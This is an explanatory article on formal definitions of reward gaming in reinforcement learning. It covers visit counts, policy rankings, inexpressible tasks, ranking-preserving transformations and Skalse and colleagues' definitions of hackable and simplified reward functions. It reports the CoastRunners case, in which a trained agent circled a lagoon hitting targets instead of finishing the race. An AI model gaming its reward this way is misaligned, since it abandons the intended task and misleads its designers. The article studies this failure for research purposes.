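# Formal definitions of reward gaming based on how reward functions rank policies

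## How does a reward function rank policies?

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is a failure in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The program collects more reward but does worse at the task its designers had in mind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives what it presents as the first formal definition of the phenomenon. The definition compares how reward functions rank policies, or ways of behaving, regardless of how the program learns. Each reward function ranks all the possible policies from worse to better, and two reward functions may rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

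A much-cited example is the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company trained to maximise the score. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to the reward, because the points for targets had changed which behaviour was optimal, so a better learner would have had no incentive to leave the lagoon.

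Given a proxy reward function, the true reward function and the rules of the environment, we would like to know before training anything whether optimising the proxy might reduce the true reward. Skalse and colleagues first ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, then take up the somewhat simpler question of whether optimising it could ever make behaviour worse. They argue that the training of deep networks is poorly understood and often stops short of the optimum, so they make no assumptions about the path training takes. Instead, they compare how the two reward functions rank policies, and call the pair hackable if the functions rank some two policies in strictly opposite order.

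### States, actions and policies

The program that acts is the agent. A state is a situation in which the agent may find itself, and an action is a choice open to it there; in the boat race a state might record the boat's position and speed and which targets are standing, and an action might be a turn of the rudder. A transition function gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to taking action a in state s. (If the reward also depends on the state that comes next, one averages over the possible next states and is back to R(s,a).)

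Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the first step is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, a half at the second and a quarter at the third.

Together, these components make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The environment is everything in the process except the reward function. We separate the two because definitions of reward gaming compare different reward functions in the same environment. Throughout, we assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

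A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. Both kinds are stationary, meaning that their probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues let a non-stationary policy depend on the entire history of states and actions, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which builds on their work, lets it depend on the time step. Below, "policy" without an adjective means a stationary policy.

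A policy collects a series of rewards as it runs in the environment. The sum of these rewards, each multiplied by its discount, varies from run to run because the starting state, the transitions and perhaps the policy involve chance. The expected value of this sum is the policy's return, J(π), where π is the policy. A policy with the highest return is optimal. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the field's central aim as learning a near-optimal policy from noisy data, without an accurate description of the environment.

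The return gives every policy a number, so it ranks all policies, with ties allowed. This ranking is called the policy ordering. The order of suboptimal policies also matters for reward gaming, because training passes through many policies that are far from optimal and may well end at one of them.

Every case of reward gaming involves two reward functions: the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and the proxy reward, which the agent optimises. In the boat race, the proxy was the game's score, and the designers had not written down the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, think real tasks are so hard to capture in full that it is often better to treat any reward function in use as a proxy.

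### Visit counts

The return looks like an awkward object, an expected value of an infinite sum along a random path. One change of bookkeeping makes it simple. Instead of following the path and noting the reward at each step, count how often the policy takes each action in each state. Let a visit at step t count for γᵗ, and average over all the chance involved. The result is the policy's visit count for that state and action, which much of the literature calls its occupancy measure:

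F(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. A policy has one discounted sum of these probabilities for each state-action pair. These sums add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action in one state at each step.

To get from here to the return, write the expected reward at step t as a sum over state-action pairs, each reward times the probability of earning it at that step:

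J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s,a)

The inner sum runs over all pairs (s,a). The number R(s,a) does not depend on t, so one may swap the two sums and pull it out in front. What then stands behind it is the definition of F(s,a), and therefore

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the policy's corresponding visit count, so the return is linear in the visit counts. For any reward function, if one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its return is also halfway between theirs. Skalse and colleagues call this linearity a key insight of their paper, and their strongest negative result depends on it.

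Visit counts also leave out some information about a policy. They record how often it takes each action in each state, with earlier steps weighted more, but not the order in which these steps occur. If a policy never reaches a state, changing its behaviour there changes none of the counts. Two policies with the same counts get the same return under every reward function of this kind, so none of these functions can rank one policy above the other.

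### A world with two states

Skalse and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 always leads to state 1. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. The policy πij takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1, so there are four deterministic policies.

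The policy π00 takes action 0 in both states, which moves the agent to state 0 and keeps it there. The agent starts in state 0 or state 1 with probability 0.5 each, so the first step adds 0.5 to both F(0,0) and F(1,0). From the second step on, the agent is always in state 0 taking action 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 to F(0,0). The totals are F(0,0) = 1.5 and F(1,0) = 0.5, and the other two counts are zero. The policy π10 changes state at every step. Since the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it is equally likely to be in either state at every later step. The total count of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 therefore splits evenly, giving F(0,1) = F(1,0) = 1.

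| Policy | Behaviour | F(0,0) | F(0,1) | F(1,0) | F(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | goes to state 0 and stays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π01 | stays where it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π10 | changes state at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π11 | goes to state 1 and stays | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A simplified version of the boat race fits in this world. Let the true reward be 1 for every step that the agent spends in state 1, the finish, and 0 otherwise. Let the proxy reward be 1 for every change of state, as a crude sign that the boat is moving, and 0 otherwise. The true return is then F(1,0) + F(1,1), which is 0.5 for π00, 1 for π01, 1 for π10 and 1.5 for π11. The proxy return is F(0,1) + F(1,0), which is 0.5, 0, 2 and 0.5 in the same order. The best policy under the true reward is π11, which reaches the finish and stays there, but the best policy under the proxy is π10, which keeps alternating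 between the two states. Switching from π11 to π10 raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1.

### Why visit counts and not action probabilities

The return is not linear in a policy's action probabilities, though these are perhaps the more natural way to describe a policy, since a policy is defined by them. Let p be the probability of action 1 in state 0, and q the probability of action 1 in state 1. The discounted time in state 1 is (1 + 2p)/(2 + p − q), which is also the return under the true reward above. If q = 1, the agent never leaves state 1 once it is there, and the return is 1 at p = 0, 1.33 at p = 0.5, and 1.5 at p = 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds twice as much return as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

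Each visit count is a product, F(s,a) = w(s) · π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state and w(s) is the discounted time spent in the state, which depends on what the policy does in other states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves more generally that, for any finite Markov decision process, the return is a rational function of the action probabilities, meaning one polynomial divided by another.

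As a result, mixing two policies is different from mixing their action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. Mixing the policies "always left" and "always right" means choosing a direction at the start and sticking to it. Mixing their action probabilities means choosing again at every step, so the agent moves back and forth around the middle. The two kinds of mixing also give different returns in the two-state world. If the agent tosses a coin once and follows π00 on heads and π11 on tails, the proxy return is the average of 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.5. If it tosses a coin at every step instead, it changes state half the time, and the proxy return is 1.

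The policy that tosses once is non-stationary because it has to remember the result. Its visit counts are the average of the two rows in the table, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). A stationary policy can have the same counts. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives that policy's action probabilities, which are 0.75 for staying and 0.25 for moving in either state. Every reward function gives the two policies the same return, even though the first stays in one state after the first step and the second keeps moving between states.

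### The picture in the plane

Four visit counts would seem to call for a drawing in four dimensions. Two are enough, because the counts are not free to vary independently. The discounted time in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of arrivals. For state 0 this means

F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F(0,0) + F(1,0))

since action 0 is the only way to arrive. State 1 has an equation of the same form. Two linear equations in four unknowns leave a plane, and all four policies lie in it.

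We can draw the four policies with π00 at (0,0), π01 at (1,0) and π10 at (0,1). Going from π00 to π01 changes the four counts by (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1), and going from π00 to π10 changes them by (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Going from π00 to π11 changes them by (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5), which is one and a half times the first change plus half the second, so π11 is at (1.5, 0.5). The horizontal coordinate is F(1,1), how much the policy stays in state 1, and the vertical coordinate is F(0,1), how much it moves there from state 0.

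The four points are the corners of an irregular quadrilateral, with π00 opposite π11 and π01 opposite π10. Visit counts cannot be negative, and on each side one of them is zero, meaning that the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state. On the bottom side, from π00 to π01, it never takes action 1 in state 0. All points other than the corners represent stochastic policies. At any point inside the quadrilateral, all four counts are positive, and dividing them as above gives the action probabilities. The policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 lies at (0.5, 0.5), and the policy that stays with probability 0.75 lies at (0.75, 0.25), the midpoint between π00 and π11.

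The two-state picture extends to larger worlds. Karwowski and colleagues state that the visit counts of all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' counts, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. With |S| states and |A| actions, this set lies in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which gives 2 for the two-state world. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes the set as a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with sides given by linear constraints. Drawing it soon becomes impractical, since ten states and four actions already give 30 dimensions and over a million deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues note that a policy's visit counts can be estimated from sample runs, though this may take substantial resources and the estimates may be noisy.

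What does a reward function look like in this picture? Because the return is linear, its value at the point (x, y) is

J(π00) + x · (J(π01) − J(π00)) + y · (J(π10) − J(π00))

The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other two are slopes, one for each axis, and together they make an arrow in the plane. Policies further in the direction of the arrow rank higher, and policies on the same line at right angles to the arrow tie. The ranking therefore depends on the four rewards only through the arrow's direction.

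The picture also shows why some optimal policy is always deterministic. As a contour line moves in the direction of the arrow, the last part of the quadrilateral it touches is either a corner, which is a deterministic policy, or a whole side with a corner at each end. In the caricature, the true reward's arrow is (0.5, 0.5), which points up and to the right, and the last corner is π11. The proxy's arrow is (−0.5, 1.5), which points steeply up and slightly to the left, and the last corner is π10. The policies on the side joining these two corners all go to state 1 from state 0, and differ only in how likely they are to leave state 1, the finish. Moving along this side towards π10 goes with the proxy's arrow and against the true one, so the more often the agent leaves the finish, the higher its proxy return and the lower its true return.

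## Which rankings can reward functions produce, and when do two produce the same one?

The ranking depends only on the arrow's direction, so turning the arrow through a full circle gives every ranking that a reward function can produce in the two-state world, except the trivial one in which all policies tie.

### Turning the arrow

The arrow's two components are the differences in return along the axes. From the changes in visit counts, they are

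horizontal: J(π01) − J(π00) = R(1,1) − 0.5 · R(0,0) − 0.5 · R(1,0)

vertical: J(π10) − J(π00) = R(0,1) + 0.5 · R(1,0) − 1.5 · R(0,0)

Two policies tie when the arrow is at right angles to the line joining their points. The four deterministic policies form six pairs, and no two of the joining lines are parallel, so each pair ties at two opposite directions that no other pair shares. These twelve directions divide the circle into twelve sectors, and the ranking of the four policies stays the same within each sector. At a boundary between sectors, two policies next to each other in the ranking tie, and on the other side their order is reversed.

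Reward functions can produce 12 of the 4! = 24 strict orderings of the four policies. Skalse and colleagues found the same number with a program that searches for a reward function to produce each ordering. The table lists the six orderings that rank π00 below π11, in the sequence they appear as the arrow turns anticlockwise. The other six are these reversed, because pointing the arrow the opposite way reverses every preference.

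| Arrow turns from | to | Ranking, worst to best | Tie on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | (1, −1) | π10 < π00 < π11 < π01 | π01 = π11 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | π10 < π00 < π01 < π11 | π00 = π10 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | π00 < π10 < π01 < π11 | π01 = π10 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | π00 < π01 < π10 < π11 | π10 = π11 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 1) | π00 < π01 < π11 < π10 | π00 = π01 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | π01 < π00 < π11 < π10 | π00 = π11 |

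At the starting direction, (1, −3), π00 and π11 tie as well. Both reward functions in the simplified boat race lie on boundaries, the true reward at (1, 1) and the proxy at (−1, 3).

The twelve missing orderings all conflict with one equation. A single coin toss between π00 and π11 has the same visit counts as choosing π01 with probability 0.75 and π10 with probability 0.25. Since returns are linear in the counts, every reward function satisfies

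2 · J(π00) + 2 · J(π11) = 3 · J(π01) + J(π10)

No reward function can therefore put both π01 and π10 above both π00 and π11, or both below, which removes eight orderings. Rearranging the equation excludes four more. It gives 2 · (J(π11) − J(π01)) = (J(π01) − J(π00)) + (J(π10) − J(π00)), so if π01 and π10 both rank above π00, then π11 must rank above π01. This makes the ordering π00 < π10 < π11 < π01 impossible. A similar step excludes π01 < π00 < π10 < π11, and the reversals of these two orderings can be excluded in the same way.

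Skalse and colleagues also found that if any three of the policies have the same return, the fourth must have it too. In the picture, no three corners lie on one line, so three of them can tie only if the arrow has length zero, and then all four tie.

The results so far cover only the four deterministic policies. Over all policies, including stochastic ones, arrows in different directions give different rankings, even if they lie in the same sector. For example, the arrows (1, 4) and (1, 8) both rank the deterministic policies π00 < π01 < π11 < π10, but they rank the policy at (0, 0.2) differently. This policy leaves state 0 with probability 1/7 and always returns from state 1. It scores 0.8 under (1, 4) and 1.6 under (1, 8), while π01 scores 1 under both, so the first arrow ranks it below π01 and the second ranks it above.

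### Preferences that no reward function expresses

Suppose the designers want the agent to take each action in exactly one of the two states, and don't mind which. They want π01 and π10 ranked above the other two policies, but no reward function produces such a ranking. Whatever function they choose as the "true" reward will therefore rank some pair of policies incorrectly, even before they introduce a proxy.

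In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this limitation in general. A Markov reward ignores the earlier history, as do all the rewards considered so far. They considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, as a partial ordering of such policies, and as a partial ordering of state-action sequences of a fixed length. For each, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. The problem remains even if the designer can choose the transition function or the discount factor along with the reward.

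In their simplest counterexample, the task accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, the two policies always have the same value, so no reward can separate them. This is rather a technicality, and assuming that the agent can reach every state excludes it. Their second counterexample is more interesting. There are two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

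The same thing happens with the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when each state can be given a list of one or more permitted actions so that the set consists of all the policies that use only permitted actions. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are permitted in every square, so a policy that goes left in one square and right in the next is optimal too. The rule also implies that no reward makes a stochastic policy the only optimal one, so a reward can't single out playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

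For any policy, some reward function makes it optimal. Skalse and colleagues construct one by assigning a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy under this reward. But a reward function can't always put the remaining policies in an arbitrary order.

A weaker demand would let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as they are all higher than those of the unacceptable policies. Abel and colleagues found that some tasks meet only this weaker demand. In the two-state world, a designer who wants to rule out only π11 can't give the other three policies the same return without also giving it to π11. But the ordering π11 < π01 < π10 < π00, the reverse of one in the table, satisfies the weaker demand. The task of taking each action in exactly one state fails even the weaker demand,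 because π01 and π10 can't both rank above the other two policies.

### A test for whether a reward function exists

For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first computes the visit counts of those policies and of their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then treats the rewards as unknowns and sets two conditions:

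- all acceptable policies have the same return;
- every neighbour's return is lower by at least some margin ε.

The algorithm looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. Each return is a sum of known visit counts times unknown rewards, so the conditions are linear and finding the largest ε is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards found express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

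For the set {π01, π10}, the neighbours are π00 and π11. If v is the return that both acceptable policies must share, the equation above becomes J(π00) + J(π11) = 2v. The neighbours' returns can't both be lower than v, so the largest possible ε is 0 and the algorithm reports that the task has no reward function. For the set {π10}, the neighbours are again π00 and π11, but J(π01) can now be lower than J(π10). Both neighbours' returns can then be lower than J(π10) too, which allows a positive ε.

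The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the rewards may be any real numbers. If the designer must choose them from a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and probably none exists. The algorithm can also search for one reward function that expresses a task in several environments at once. Such a function may not exist even when each environment has a suitable one, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may be unable to choose a reward function that is sure to express the task.

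To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no reward function. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This makes sense because making two very different policies optimal also makes every combination of their actions optimal. Random sets are not the tasks people care about, and the trends may be specific to the environments chosen, but the failures evidently go beyond a few contrived cases.

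They also tested a reward that the algorithm had designed. The environment was a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of them with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

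### Richer objectives

One way around these limits is to use a reward with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to separate a set of acceptable policies from the rest. It also shows that, except in degenerate cases, a reward with several components can do this for every set of deterministic policies.

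Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering the other can. They compare orderings, not just optimal policies, because training often stops short of the optimum.

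Several of the alternatives change the ordinary return only slightly. One applies a function to the expected return. If the objective in the simplified boat race is to bring the true return as close to 1 as possible, π01 and π10 come first and the other two policies tie below them. No Markov reward can produce this ordering. Another, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. For example, a bonus for randomness can make equal probabilities for rock, paper and scissors the unique optimum. Reward machines add a small memory so that the reward can depend on earlier events. Linear temporal logic evaluates a whole run using a formula built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

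Subramani and colleagues prove that regularised learning, a function applied to the return, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other four cannot. Some very general objectives can express everything that less general ones can, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. Markov rewards therefore remain the usual choice, and many methods that learn a reward from human judgements assume that a Markov reward can express the task.

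### When two reward functions give the same ranking

Reward functions that seem to describe different tasks can produce the same ranking. We can write a reward function for the two-state world as [[R(0,0), R(0,1)], [R(1,0), R(1,1)]]. The function [[0, 3], [2, 1]], which Skalse and colleagues use as an example, rewards every action except staying in state 0. The function [[0, 4], [0, 0]] rewards only moving from state 0 to state 1. The formulas for the arrow give (0, 4) for both functions, so both rank all policies the same way.

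Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions order all policies in an environment the same way if and only if potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, applied in any order, can turn the first into the second. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, and they needed to know when an inferred function is as good as the true one. Here we let the reward also depend on the next state s' and write it R(s,a,s').

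**Potential shaping.** Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state. The new reward is

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, and so on. Each positive term cancels with the negative term of the next step, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, the negative of the average potential of the starting state, and the ranking stays the same. If the points for targets in the boat race had taken this form, circling in the lagoon would have earned no more of them than finishing the course.

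Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies. Designers use it to give a learner earlier hints without changing the task. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, in which all states have the same potential.

The two functions above differ by shaping. Take [[0, 3], [2, 1]] and give state 0 a potential of 0 and state 1 a potential of 2. With γ = 0.5, arriving in state 1 adds 1 and acting from state 1 subtracts 2:

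- R(0,0) = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0
- R(0,1) = 3 + 1 − 0 = 4
- R(1,0) = 2 + 0 − 2 = 0
- R(1,1) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

The returns of π00, π01, π10 and π11 change from 1, 1, 5 and 3 to 0, 0, 4 and 2. Each return falls by 1, the average potential at the start, so the ranking stays π00 = π01 < π11 < π10.

Shaping a constant reward gives a reward function that is trivial but doesn't look trivial. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that such functions always exist. For example, applying the same potential to a reward of zero everywhere gives [[0, 1], [−2, −1]]. This seems to reward moving to state 1 and penalize leaving it, yet every policy's return is −1.

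**S'-redistribution** may change the rewards for particular next states as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. The capital S' denotes the next state as a random variable. If an action leads to one state with probability 0.75 and to another with probability 0.25, one may lower the reward for the first outcome by 1 and raise it for the second by 3. No policy's return changes, because the return depends only on the expected reward. Rewards for transitions that never happen may change freely. In the two-state world, each action has only one possible result, so those are the only changes this transformation allows, and it does nothing once we write rewards as R(s,a).

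Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies keep the same ranking. A negative number would reverse the ranking, and zero would make every policy tie.

It is easy to see that these changes preserve the ranking. It is harder to show that no others do, but for rewards written as R(s,a), counting dimensions shows why. The two-state world has four rewards and the arrow has two components, so the reward functions with an arrow of zero form a two-dimensional family. Shaping rewards all belong to this family, and they fill it because shaping has two free numbers, Φ(0) and Φ(1), and different choices always change the rewards differently. If two reward functions rank all policies alike, their arrows point the same way. Once one is scaled so that the arrows are equally long, the difference between the reward functions has an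 arrow of zero and so must come from shaping. The same count works in larger worlds, where subtracting |S| potentials from |S| · |A| rewards leaves |S|(|A| − 1), the number of dimensions of the visit counts.

A two-state reward function has four degrees of freedom. Shaping accounts for two and scale for one, so the ranking determines only the fourth, the angle of the arrow. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of whether the functions agree, since it can be large when the rankings are identical and small when they are opposite.

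The equivalence holds only for a given environment, because shaping depends on the discount factor and S'-redistribution depends on the transition function. Suppose someone sets a reward of 100 for choosing action 0 in state 0 and landing in state 1. In the two-state world this never happens, so the reward has no effect. If the action led to state 1 one time in ten, it would earn 10 more on average in state 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any reward function and any two transition functions, some S'-redistribution under the first gives any desired expected rewards under the second, for every state and action where the two transition functions differ. Two reward functions can therefore rank all policies the same way in a simulator but very differently in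 the real world.

### Keeping only the best policies

Many more changes are allowed if all that matters is which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe them exactly and call them optimality-preserving transformations. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as the new value of being there. The new reward R₂ must then satisfy, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γ · ψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

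with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under the old reward. The left-hand side is the value of taking action a and then collecting ψ from the next state. The old optimal actions reach the new value and all others fall short, by as much or as little as one likes. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all meet this condition, but so do changes that rearrange everything below the top.

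Under [[0, 4], [0, 0]] the only optimal policy is π10. If we set both new values to zero, the two actions that π10 takes must have reward 0, and the other two may have any negative reward. For example, [[−1, 0], [0, −5]] gives π00, π01, π10 and π11 the returns −1.5, −6, 0 and −7.5. π10 is still the best policy, but π11 has gone from second place to last. In the plane, π10 remains the best policy as the arrow turns from (1, 3) to (−1, 0), through four of the twelve orderings.

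A learner that is sure to find the optimum would do equally well with either function. For other learners, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering. If training stopped at π11, the agent would have the second-best of the four policies under the first function and the worst under the second.

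## When can one reward function be gamed by another?

A designer doesn't need a proxy to be equivalent to the true reward. If the proxy sometimes ties a better policy with a worse one but never ranks the worse one higher, no change of policy that raises the proxy's return can lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues based their definition on this weaker standard.

### The definition

Take an environment, a set of policies Π, and two reward functions R₁ and R₂ with returns J₁ and J₂. The two functions are hackable if Π contains policies π and π' such that

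J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

If Π contains no such pair of policies, the functions are unhackable. A single pair makes them hackable, however small the disagreement. Both inequalities are strict, so if one function ties two policies, the other can rank them either way without making the functions hackable. The two functions in the simplified boat race are hackable because they rank π10 and π11 in opposite orders.

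A pair of reward functions is always unhackable if the two are equivalent or if one is trivial. Equivalent reward functions rank the policies in Π identically. A trivial reward function gives every policy in Π the same return, so it has no strict ranking for another function to reverse. Neither case helps a designer much, since the first requires a proxy that already ranks every policy correctly and the second gives the agent nothing to learn from. No other unhackable pairs exist once Π includes all stochastic policies, so the examples below use only deterministic policies.

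If a proxy is unhackable and training ends at a policy with a higher proxy return than the one it started from, the true return will have risen or stayed the same, whatever happened in between. But the true return can fall if the proxy return stays the same.

### Why the definition is symmetric

The definition treats the two functions alike, even though one is the proxy that the agent optimises and the other is what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues point out that considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return keeps rising would not remove this symmetry, because two policies already make a sequence. If R₁ is the proxy, moving from π to π' raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, and if R₂ is the proxy, moving from π' to π does the same.

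The argument works because the definition doesn't restrict how training moves between policies. Training may be any search that tends towards higher proxy return, even one that never finds a local optimum. The definition therefore covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no real learner would visit one after the other. This is a cautious choice, and weaker definitions relax it.

Unhackability is not transitive. R₁ and R₃ may be hackable even if R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and R₂ and R₃ are too. The quickest proof uses a trivial reward function, which is unhackable with every other reward function. If unhackability were transitive, no two reward functions could be hackable.

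The same thing happens when none of the reward functions is trivial. The four reward functions below, all for the two-state world, differ only in the rewards they assign to moving from state 0 to state 1 and to staying in state 1. They assign zero reward to the other two actions.

| Function | Pay for moving to 1 | Pay for staying in 1 | J(π00) | J(π01) | J(π10) | J(π11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
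| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Functions A and B are unhackable because their rankings differ only in that B ties π10 and π11. B and C are unhackable for the same reason. But A ranks π11 above π10 and C ranks it below, so A and C are hackable. A designer who started from A and raised the reward for moving, first from 2 to 3 and then from 3 to 4, would find each new version unhackable with respect to the previous one. To catch the problem, the designer would have to check every revision against the true reward.

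### Simplification and refinement

B leaves out a distinction that A makes and otherwise agrees with it. This is roughly what people have in mind when they call a proxy a simpler version of the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues define it separately. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if, for all policies π and π' in Π,

- J₁(π) < J₁(π') implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π');
- J₁(π) = J₁(π') implies J₂(π) = J₂(π');

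and some two policies tie under R₂ but not under R₁.

The first condition alone is unhackability. The second requires policies that tie under R₁ to tie under R₂ as well, and the last rules out equivalent functions. Unlike unhackability, simplification has a direction. If R₂ is a simplification of R₁, then R₁ is a refinement of R₂. A trivial function simplifies every non-trivial one, which Skalse and colleagues call a trivial simplification.

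B simplifies both A and C, so A and C are refinements of B. Because the pair A and C is hackable, two refinements of the same function can rank two policies in opposite orders. This cannot happen with two simplifications of the same function. If the first simplification ranks π strictly above π', the original function must do so too, because a simplification cannot break ties or reverse preferences. The second simplification then ranks π at least as high as π'.

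Skalse's online summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains why one might hope for useful simplifications of reward functions. Such simplifications are easy to find for functions in general. For example, tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is zero for all negative numbers and rises only above zero. ReLU therefore doesn't distinguish between negative numbers as tanh does, but any change that increases ReLU also increases tanh. If reward functions behaved like this, designers could leave out many details of what people want and still have a proxy that was safe to optimise.

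### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues test this hope on a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Each room has a reward of zero or more, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. We can write a reward function as a list of its three rewards, in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

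A proxy can simplify the true reward by leaving out a room. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen. If the proxy ranks one policy above another, the first must clean at least one more room than the second, not counting the kitchen. The second can make up for this only by cleaning the kitchen, which at best makes the two equal under the true reward, so the pair is unhackable.

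Yet neither function simplifies the other. The true reward gives the same value to cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, while the proxy gives them 1 and 0. The proxy gives the same value to cleaning all three rooms and cleaning just the attic and bedroom, while the true reward gives them 3 and 2. Two functions can therefore be unhackable even when each gives different values to policies that the other values equally. The second tie also shows that unhackability is a weak guarantee, because a robot that has been cleaning the whole house can stop cleaning the kitchen and lose a third of the true return without any change in the proxy return.

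Leaving out the bedroom as well gives the proxy [1, 0, 0], which makes the pair hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

Another way to simplify is to treat rooms of somewhat different value as equal. The table compares the proxy [1, 1, 1], which just counts clean rooms, with two possible true rewards.

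| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True [1, 1.5, 2] | True [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
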